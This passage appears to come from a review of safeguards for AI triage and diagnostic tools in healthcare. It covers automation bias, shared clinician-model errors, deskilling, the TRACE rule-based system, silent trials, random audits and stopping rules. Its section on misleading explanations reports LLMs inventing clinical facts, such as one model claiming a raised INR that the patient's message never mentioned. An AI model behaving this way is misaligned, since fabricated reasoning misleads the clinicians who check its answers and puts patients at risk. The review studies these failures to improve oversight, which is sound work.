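1. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer.
2. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information.
3. Evaluators score both against a reference standard chosen in advance.
4. They count the cases in which both were right, only the model was wrong, only the clinician was wrong, and both were wrong.

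In an invented example of 1,000 cases at one hospital, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). The observed rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times that, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5% is above 0.71%, so the hospital can't treat its clinicians as an independent check on the model.

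A hospital might reject a model if the shared-error rate exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected from unrelated errors, with a stricter limit for cases that could end in serious harm. Applying such a limit takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The smaller audit would contain only about seven shared errors, too few for a precise estimate. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases, so several hospitals would probably need to pool their results, as they would for audits of patient groups.

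Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has tested an LLM on its own cases and published these four counts. They recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the tool, because the first round can't show what clinicians do once they see the model's answer.

### Following wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the completed trial. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six vignettes and could consult the model if they wished. One group saw its ordinary suggestions, while the other saw suggestions with deliberate, clinically important errors in three of the six cases.

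The doctors who saw the errors lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, according to Amoei and colleagues. If that is an average over all six cases, and the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those three was about twice as large. The AI's errors still misled these doctors after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

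Radiologists were even more easily misled in an earlier experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

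| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the damage done by wrong advice. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't measure how well the radiologists performed without AI. For example, a radiologist who would have rated 60% of cases correctly alone might gain 20 points from good advice and lose 40 from bad advice, but the table would show only the 60-point gap between the two results. The AI's suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a hospital would accept. Rarer errors would mislead radiologists less often, but might leave them less alert to each one.

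Experience protected readers more when the software raised false alarms on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, with and without AI. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, the inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. For the very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both with and without AI. The study had too few readers to prove that experts are immune to false alarms.

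Incorrect advice from people can also mislead doctors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Adding a second doctor who sees the first one's answer may therefore have the same weakness.

How often this leads to errors in practice depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of lung pathology software in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 readings, the loss of accuracy met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. That is 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong, which indicates how well people resist its mistakes and is much better than the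 mammography results. It is also 0.2% of all readings, but that figure mostly reflects how accurate the software was.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of an LLM deployed in African primary care, in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical notes. The clinicians' review had failed to remove these recommendations, though their presence in the notes doesn't prove that patients were harmed.

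### Missing what the software did not flag

Staff can check a false alarm, but a low urgency level gives a nurse no particular reason to look again.

An eye-tracking study tested how ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service performed when AI failed to flag a cancer. The readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time with AI.

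Of the cancers that the software missed, the readers missed about 29% without AI and about 61% with it. If clinicians checking a triage system behaved the same way, and the system missed 10% of emergencies, the clinicians and the system would both miss about 2.9% of all emergencies when the clinicians worked alone, and about 6.1% when they saw the system's output. An audit that used only the clinicians' unaided answers would therefore underestimate how many emergencies are missed when clinicians use the system.

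These numbers don't apply directly to an emergency department. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and a nurse can see and speak to her patient, unlike a radiologist who has only the image. But the study suggests why a reviewer who is reliable alone may not be reliable when checking an AI's work.

### Time and permission to disagree

A reviewer who suspects a mistake needs time to investigate it. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals, ten of whom had used an AI triage system. They note that a triage nurse has three to five minutes to weigh a patient's complaints, vital signs and history. One nurse recalled that a series of windows popped up as she entered a patient's details, and that by the time she had dealt with them,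 five or six more patients were waiting.

Nurses who had used the system could change its result, but had no clear rule for when they should. Mao and colleagues argue that junior nurses may follow the AI because they lack experience, while senior nurses may hesitate to overrule it in case a dispute follows. Fear of blame can therefore keep the nurses best able to spot an error from correcting it. But the study collected nurses' views and didn't observe how often they deferred to the AI.

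One experiment suggests that time pressure makes mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these and abandoned a right one in 38, so at this threshold the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good.

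The 38 overturned answers are about 7% of all assessments. They would be a larger share of the assessments in which the AI was wrong, and that share would better measure how well the experts resisted the AI's errors. The 7% rate stayed about the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. This finding is tentative because the researchers had too little usable data for their planned statistical tests.

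### Better advice without better decisions

Emergency dispatchers must decide quickly whether a caller is describing a cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, some dispatchers received an alert when a machine-learning model detected a likely arrest during a call. The model recognised arrests well, but its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition of them.

An alert can help only if the dispatcher has missed the cardiac arrest and then acts on the alert. Suppose dispatchers recognise 90 of every 100 arrests on their own, and a model detects 85, including 6 of the 10 they miss. If they act on every alert, recognition rises from 90 to 96. If they dismiss half the alerts for those six patients, it rises to 93. A trial could easily fail to detect such a small difference, although it would matter greatly to the three patients whose arrests were recognised because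 of the alert. For a hospital choosing a tool, the model's overall accuracy therefore matters less than how many of the staff's misses it detects.

In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 far outscored the doctors who used it. The estimated effect of GPT-4 access on doctors' scores ranged from a 4-point drop to an 8-point gain (95% confidence interval), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation.

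Sánchez suggests that the difference may come from how easily a clinician can check the advice. A doctor can quickly judge whether a marked spot on a scan is suspicious, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If this untested idea is right, a bare recommendation of "level 3" will be hard to check, because the nurse has to triage the patient herself to do so.

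### Nurses who agree with TriageGO

The TriageGO study found somewhat better recognition of critical illness after three departments introduced the tool. Taylor and colleagues also found that nurses who often agreed with the tool performed better than it did alone, while those who seldom agreed performed worse. A manager might conclude that nurses should agree with it more.

Skilled nurses would agree with a good tool more often than less skilled nurses even if none of them looked at it. Suppose a tool that classifies patients as urgent or not urgent is right 80% of the time, and two nurses assess the same patients without seeing its answers. One nurse is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are unrelated to the tool's. The better nurse will match the tool for 74% of patients and the weaker nurse for 56%, although the tool has had no effect on either nurse's accuracy.

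The nurses' patients may also have differed. A nurse who sees mostly clear-cut cases will tend to be right, and to agree with the tool, more often than one who sees more ambiguous cases. The study's scoring could also make nurses look less accurate if they overrode the tool to help a patient in severe pain, because it gave no credit for doing so.

This result is a reason not to simply demand more agreement. A nurse who always accepted the tool's recommendation would be exactly as accurate as the tool. The nurses who often agreed with it were more accurate, so they must have disagreed with it in some cases, and those disagreements must have helped more than they hurt. Pressure to accept every recommendation would remove that advantage.

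A hospital could learn more by hiding the AI's recommendation for a random sample of patients and comparing each nurse's decisions with and without it. It could also check whether the nurses who often agreed with the AI were more accurate before the hospital adopted the tool.

### When reviewers disagree with one another

Human review also relies on clinicians being able to recognise a bad decision. Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 decisions by AI systems in hospital cardiology cases. An LLM judge had already labelled each one as the first error in its case. The raters saw the patient's final diagnosis and the evidence available when the AI made the decision.

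The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the matches expected by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Question about the decision | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Did it contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
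| Was it clinically unacceptable? | 0.04 |

A kappa of 0.04 means that the raters agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, not that they agreed 4% of the time. If each rater called half of the decisions unacceptable, they would agree on about 52% of them, compared with 50% by chance. If each called 90% unacceptable, they would agree on about 83%, compared with 82% by chance. Kappa tends to be low when cases resemble one another, and the judge had selected all of these as errors. Raters might agree more on ordinary decisions, including many that are plainly fine.

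In a later part of the study, three annotators reviewed each of 150 errors the judge had selected, with a senior doctor settling the widest disagreements, and confirmed only 84. Annotators agreed more about whether a final diagnosis was acceptable than about whether earlier decisions, such as triage, were valid or harmful. The clinicians who rated home-monitoring readings in the Sentinel study also disagreed often.

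Review is a weaker safeguard when reviewers can't agree on what counts as a mistake. Whether staff stop a questionable decision may depend on who is on duty, and a hospital will struggle to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Asking several people to review each case gives more consistent answers, but a department can't do that for every patient.

Spotting an error doesn't guarantee a safe decision either. Chen and colleagues replayed the 150 cases and gave the AI systems different kinds of feedback.

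| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next decision | New potentially unsafe decision soon after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Explanation and corrected action | 73.6% | 30.2% |

("Soon after" means within the next two decision points.)

Rejecting the AI's answer without giving a reason barely helped, so a reviewer who can only accept or reject an answer may leave the underlying error in place. Explaining what was wrong worked much better but was also followed by more new problems, possibly because the systems kept following the correction after new test results had made it out of date. A model drafted the corrections, and the annotators judged 72% of them clinically valid, so the results don't show how well a busy doctor's own corrections would work.

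### Explanations that mislead

Developers often add explanations to help reviewers tell good AI advice from bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Many explanations of an AI's output don't show how the system reached its answer. Sánchez notes that software often produces them after the prediction, as an approximation. A small change in the input can change the explanation, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A convincing explanation may therefore increase a clinician's trust without helping her judge whether the answer is right.

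An LLM can also support a correct answer with invented facts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT Health's recorded answers to 78 vignettes with those of four smaller models. ChatGPT Health was the most accurate, choosing an acceptable triage level in 84.6% of cases. But 69.2% of its explanations included clinical details that were not in the patient's message, according to an LLM judge.

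That figure probably overstates how much was invented. The judge was a small model with strict instructions to flag any added clinical content, which can include reasonable inferences. One of the researchers' examples is also doubtful. They call a suggestion of postpartum depression in a man "biologically impossible", but fathers can become depressed after a birth too.

In another example, a man mentioned routine blood tests, and the model Mistral 7B told him that he had a raised INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. His message contained no such result, so this was clearly a fabrication. A nurse reading only the explanation might find it persuasive, and she would have to open his test results to discover the mistake. If she discovered it, she might reject a correct triage level because the reason given for it was false.

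### Loss of skill

Even a careful reviewer may become less able to work without the software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to detect polyps during colonoscopy. They compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

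| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI was introduced | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations with an adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later examinations, 39 more than they did. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

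Loss of skill is only one of the remaining explanations. Sánchez points out that the study had no randomised comparison and that the patients, the season or other conditions may have changed between the two periods. Just 19 experienced doctors did all 1,443 examinations, so changes in how a few of them worked could have affected the average. Three months is too short to show whether a decline lasts. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully once they were used to having help, which would call for a different remedy.

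The AI may still be worthwhile. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, cited by Sánchez, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic gained those 14.4 points in examinations with AI and lost 6.0 points in those without it, it would find more adenomas overall by using AI in more than about 29% of examinations. This comparison is rough because the two studies involved different patients.

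Sánchez found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI, and the Polish study did not examine triage nurses. Any loss of skill would also affect care on days when the software was available. In the example at the start of this section, the clinician caught half of the emergencies that the system missed. If her judgement declined and she caught only 40% of them, the share of emergencies missed by both would rise from 5% to 6%, with no change in the system's accuracy.

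## Which safeguards are placed at critical decisions, and do they work?

Randomised trials support one safeguard, alerting a doctor to a patient who may be in danger. Most of the others rest on past records, observational studies or reasoning alone.

An early error becomes hard to reverse at three points: when the patient is sent home, when she is placed low in the queue, and when staff close her record. The first six safeguards in the table protect individual patients at these points. The last three help a hospital judge whether the system as a whole is safe enough to use.

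| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed red-flag rules | The model explains away a danger sign | False alarms | Tests on past cases |
| Deferral to a person | The model guesses in an unclear case | Staff time | Tests on past mammograms |
| Advice on when to return | The patient gets worse at home | Worry and extra visits | Reasoning |
| Alerts that only raise urgency | The clinician overlooks a patient | Interruptions | Randomised trials of ECG alerts |
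| Clinician decides first | The clinician copies the AI | Less time saved | Reasoning and indirect experiments |
| Timed reassessment | The patient gets worse while waiting | Nursing time | Reasoning and a simulation |
| Silent trial | The tool fails in a new setting | A later launch | Failures caught in practice |
| Random audit | Nobody notices the misses | Expert time | Sampling theory |
| Preset stopping rules | Staff explain away warning signs | Some needless stops | Reasoning |

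### Sending the patient home

Suppose a woman with an ache across her chest fills in her practice's online form, and a model recommends self-care. If she follows that advice, no clinician sees her.

A fixed red-flag rule works outside the model. For example, it could send any report of chest pain in someone over 40 to a clinician, whatever the model recommends. This protects against a model that identifies a danger sign but then discounts it, as ChatGPT Health did in the asthma case. The rule won't help if it doesn't recognise "ache" as chest pain.

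Such rules can prevent many misses but raise many false alarms. If staff in the home-monitoring study had responded whenever either the AI agent or the fixed cut-offs raised an alarm, they would have missed at most two readings that needed action, instead of the 12 that the agent missed alone. But they would also have dealt with 148 to 200 false alarms instead of 52.

Deferral means that the system passes a case to a person when it is uncertain. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes German software that labels a mammogram only if it looks clearly normal or highly suspicious. The software left about 39% of mammograms in the AI group unlabelled, for radiologists to judge without its help. In an earlier test on past mammograms, this division of work gave better results than either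 the AI or the radiologists alone.

Deferring low-confidence cases to human review works only if the system reports low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. The chatbots in the psychiatric study reported high confidence in every emergency they missed, so this rule would have caught none of them. Amoei and colleagues suggest other triggers for review, such as an unusual presentation or a model that changes its answer when asked again. Each trigger gives staff more cases to review, including some the model would have judged correctly.

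If the woman stays at home, she needs to know when to seek help. Useful advice specifies a symptom, a time and where to get help, such as "call an ambulance if you become breathless" and "phone us if the ache is still there tomorrow morning". This could limit the harm from a wrong decision, but only if the patient notices the symptom and acts on it. A scheduled phone call relies less on the patient, but five-minute calls to 1,000 people would take about 83 hours. The case made here for both measures is based on reasoning, not on trials of AI triage.

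### TRACE: an LLM reads, and rules decide

Noora Health, a non-profit, runs a WhatsApp service in India that receives more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. Nurses answer them and refer emergencies for immediate care. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, explain that the service first used an LLM with a list of danger signs to identify emergencies. To understand the LLM's mistakes, staff had to read its reasoning one message at a time, and they had to run a full new evaluation whenever they changed its instructions.

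In June 2026 the service replaced this system with TRACE, which goes further than adding red-flag rules to a model. The LLM interprets the message, but fixed rules make the triage decision:

1. The LLM translates the message into English. Families write in seven languages, usually in Roman script.
2. It extracts symptoms using a vocabulary that links 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. It also looks for context, such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.
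3. A program applies rules written by clinicians to the symptoms, the context and the patient's stored profile, and marks the message as an emergency or not.
4. A nurse sees the result and can override it.

The clinicians initially wrote 231 rules. Of these, 141 depend only on the symptom; for example, a seizure is always an emergency. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a particular context. Burning urination in pregnancy counts as an emergency only with a fever, and reduced movement of the baby counts only after the first three months.

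Each step produces a readable result, so staff can find where an error began and who should correct it. Jagga and colleagues give four examples.

| Message | What went wrong | Result | Who corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman has a blood pressure of 167 | The rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk | Missed emergency | Clinicians |
| A woman has passed her due date | The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy | Missed emergency | Clinicians |
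| A woman asks about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs | The LLM recorded breathing difficulty | False alarm | Machine learning team |
| A woman is still bleeding a month after a caesarean | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding | False alarm | Clinicians |

The researchers compared TRACE with three alternatives on 427 real messages, of which 147 were emergencies. Two clinicians had labelled the messages separately, and the senior clinician's label was used when they disagreed. The two clinicians agreed on 83% of the full set of 769 messages, so some of the labels are uncertain.

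| System | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with a list of danger signs | 83 (56.5%) | 64 | 44 | $0.99 |
| LLM given the clinicians' rules | 123 (83.7%) | 24 | 87 | $0.60 |
| TRACE without context from the message | 119 (81.0%) | 28 | 71 | $0.82 |
| TRACE | 119 (81.0%) | 28 | 73 | $0.93 |

(The counts are a calculation from the published rates. The costs exclude translation.)

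Writing down the clinicians' rules brought most of the improvement. When the researchers gave the LLM those rules instead of the danger signs, its missed emergencies fell from 64 to 24, but its false alarms almost doubled. Moving the decision from the LLM to a separate program made no clear difference to accuracy. TRACE missed four more emergencies than the LLM with the same rules and raised 14 fewer false alarms, but both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, TRACE's errors do less harm overall only if a miss is less than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

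The argument for TRACE is therefore that staff can easily correct it. Noora Health decided against training a model on its own labelled messages because clinicians couldn't have read or edited the clinical policy such a model would have learned.

Jagga and colleagues say that clinicians can add rules without running a new evaluation. This is reasonable for a rule that only adds a new kind of emergency, since the worst it can do is raise false alarms. But narrowing a rule can create misses. For example, a narrower rule on bleeding after a caesarean may no longer flag a woman whose bleeding is dangerous. Clinicians could check for this with little effort by applying the new rules to symptoms that the LLM has already extracted from old messages.

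TRACE also can't ask questions, so if neither the message nor the stored profile gives the stage of pregnancy, a rule that depends on it may produce the wrong result.

### What TRACE's use has shown so far

After its launch, TRACE triaged 152,421 messages and marked 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses judged 17.8% of these to be false alarms and did not report more missed emergencies than before. Clinicians added 48 rules.

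The false alarm figure is much better than in the test, where 38% of the messages TRACE marked were not emergencies. This may be because the live messages include more plainly routine questions. In the test, TRACE wrongly marked 26% of the non-emergencies, which is more than the share of all live messages it marked. Busy nurses may also leave some false alarms unreported. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses make mistakes when labeling messages under time pressure, and plan to check the accuracy of the nurses' corrections.

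The evidence on missed emergencies is weaker because it depends on nurses noticing and reporting them. If TRACE still caught 81% of emergencies and the nurses were right about the false alarms, it would have missed about 5,500 emergencies among the 123,886 messages it left unmarked. The real number could be far lower or higher, and nurses may have recognised many of these emergencies when they answered. Noora Health has no long-term evidence on patients' health, but plans a randomised trial of the WhatsApp service as a whole.

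### Placing the patient low in the queue

Suppose the woman goes to an emergency department and a nurse gives her level 4. An AI that can only raise urgency might move her to level 2, but it could never move a patient the nurse had placed at level 2 to a less urgent level. If nurses work as carefully as before, such a tool can't cause them to miss more emergencies, but it can still harm other patients by making them wait longer.

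The strongest evidence for alerts of this kind comes from a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients, described in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. An AI analysed patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned the responsible physician when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, which is consistent with the warnings having caused it.

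A second randomised trial tested AI alerts for a type of heart attack that requires doctors to reopen a blocked artery quickly. Among emergency department patients, the median time from arrival to treatment was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without them, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

Alerts don't always bring a clear benefit. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found none in the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

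Someone must be responsible for responding to each alert, or staff may each assume that a colleague has dealt with it. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes one way to prevent this, used in a trial of software that detects a weak heart from an ECG. Only a positive result triggered an email to the patient's clinician, who received a reminder if they neither ordered a heart scan nor explained why not. But the ECG trials compared alerts with no alerts, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from sending the alerts to a particular person.

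The order in which the nurse and the AI give their answers may also matter. If the nurse records her own triage level first, she can't simply copy the AI's, and the hospital can later see how often the AI's answer changed her mind. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital finalised each decision before asking a chatbot the same question.

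The AI should not see the nurse's level either. In the randomised trial described earlier, a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians always record their judgement first, and that a second, independent clinician settle disagreements with the model. This takes time that a triage nurse may not have, and no trial cited here shows that it reduces errors. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial of another plausible safeguard, "cognitive forcing", which is meant to make people question their first impression. It did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

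The German mammography software combines these two safeguards. A radiologist reads the images first. If she finds nothing suspicious but the AI rates the examination as highly suspicious, an alert shows her where to look again. Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. They accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. Some of these women might have been diagnosed anyway, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram.

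After adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose which examinations to use the software for, which could explain some of the difference. Some of the researchers work for the software's maker, Vara. The study can't show how much the alert contributed, because the same software also labelled examinations as normal.

None of these measures helps a patient who is correctly placed at level 4 and then gets worse. Staff can notice the change only by checking the patient again. If 40 people are waiting and each needs a three-minute check every two hours, the checks occupy one nurse full time. Software could recalculate everyone's risk in seconds, but that adds little unless someone has taken new measurements. The argument for repeated checks rests on how illnesses develop, and the closest evidence is the Hamburg simulation,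 where a maximum wait for each scan shortened the longest delays.

### Closing the record

As with the home-monitoring readings, staff who close a low-priority case may never learn of a mistake, but they soon discover false alarms. A hospital that counts only the errors it hears about will therefore underestimate its misses much more than its false alarms.

Breast screening shows how large this effect can be, because programmes track women for years. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past examinations from the UK's National Health Service. The AI detected 91% of the cancers that the original screening had found. When the researchers also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, its sensitivity fell to 54%, although the AI and the mammograms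 were the same. Some of the later cancers may have been invisible at the first examination. The first human reader caught only 44% on the same measure.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found a similar pattern in Norway. The 70% of examinations that the AI rated least suspicious contained only 1.8% of the cancers found at screening, but 34.5% of those found between screening rounds. A programme might conclude from the first figure alone that it could stop reading these examinations and miss almost no cancers.

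Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if the German programme automatically closed every case the AI labelled normal, the cancer detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every case. But this estimate includes only cancers found during the study, such as the 20 that radiologists found among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal in the AI group. It doesn't count any that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

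To find hidden misses in triage, a hospital can take a random sample of low-priority cases and find out what happened to each patient. Suppose it follows up n cases and finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n**

With no misses in 300 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%, so a service that closes 50,000 low-priority cases a year could still be missing up to 500 emergencies. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no misses, as in the security example.

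Even a small audit can reveal a serious problem, though. If TRACE had left 5,500 emergencies unmarked, a random sample of 300 unmarked messages would contain about 13 of them.

Amoei and colleagues want reviewers to concentrate on cases with warning signs, such as an unusual presentation, instead of checking a fixed share of all cases. Reviewers should find more errors per hour this way, but the hospital can't measure how often the system misses patients whose cases showed no warning signs unless it also reviews some randomly chosen cases. They separately recommend regular checks on samples from practice.

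Auditors also need to find out what happened to patients, not just reread the record. If the woman's form mentions only an ache and tiredness, a second reader may agree that it looks harmless. A phone call two weeks later, or a search of hospital admissions, could reveal that she had a heart attack. If 60 of 300 patients don't answer the phone, the auditors shouldn't assume they are well, because some may have died or be in hospital.

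### Running the system in silence first

A hospital can find some failures before they affect anyone by running a silent trial. *STEP* (2026) describes a form of this trial in which a fixed version of the system analyses live cases in its intended setting, but staff can't see its output. The same paper cites *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which found 75 silent trials in 16 countries.

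*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows that silent trials can reveal failures that earlier testing missed. The model in the study used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on test images from the original dataset, but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial from August to December 2020. The model had marked every kidney as blocked, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

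No child's care had depended on the model's faulty predictions. Most of the problem came from the image format, because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. The researchers had first suspected a difference in the new patients, who were younger and had more blocked kidneys on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. After the researchers retrained the model, it reached an AUC of 0.91 in a second silent trial.

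Kelly and colleagues found a different problem when they ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 London sites. The AI still ranked examinations well, with an AUC of 0.98, but the researchers had set its threshold using data from 2016, and these women were screened in 2023. At the two screening services, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for more tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. The 9,266 examinations included only 73 cancers found at screening, so the trial provided much better evidence about false alarms than about missed cancers.

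Both examples support testing a tool locally even if it has worked elsewhere. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also argue for this in *Artificial intelligence in context*. But researchers rarely test tools this way in emergency care. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) reviewed 46 papers on software that processes text in emergency departments. Only one collected its data alongside live care, and none reported that a department was using the software.

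A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the output, so the hospital still needs a gradual launch. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda Health kept its tool running silently for clinicians who did not yet have access. Penda could then compare the alerts seen by clinicians with access to those the others would have seen. It also quickly reviewed any case where a patient was harmed.

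### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule, written before launch, sets out which results will pause a tool and who has the authority to pause it. Without one, staff who have invested in the tool may find a separate excuse for each of its mistakes. In the AMIE study, for example, supervising doctors had four fixed reasons to end a chat. Amoei and colleagues recommend that named people have the power to pause a tool and that they order a new audit after any major software change or sign of danger.

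A stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital accepts a miss rate of 1% among low-priority cases and follows up 300 of these cases at random each month. It expects about three misses and pauses the tool if it finds seven or more. If the true miss rate rises to 3%, there is about an 80% chance that the hospital will pause the tool in the first month. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance of a needless pause is only about 3% in any month, but about one in three over a year. A lower threshold would detect a rise sooner, but it would also pause a safe tool more often.

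Kelly and colleagues found that the women who attended screening differed markedly from week to week, and warn that this makes a real change in the AI's performance hard to detect. The hospital also needs a plan for the hours after it pauses the tool. If a department has reduced its triage staff because it relies on the tool, a pause could be more dangerous than leaving the tool on.

### Three layers of oversight for a head CT scan

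In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for deciding who should watch an AI system, what they need to see and what they can do about a problem. One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. They divide oversight of this software into three layers.

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they watch | What they can do |
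|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The AI's output for this patient | Override it, ask for a second opinion or alert other teams |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Trends in alerts, overrides, incidents and reporting times | Change, restrict or suspend the AI |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits, reports of harm and negligence claims | Order corrections or withdraw approval |

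Suppose the AI misses a small bleed and the scan waits two hours. The radiologist then sees the bleed, corrects the report and calls the neurosurgeons. She has prevented a missed diagnosis, but she couldn't prevent the delay, because she had no reason to open that scan earlier.

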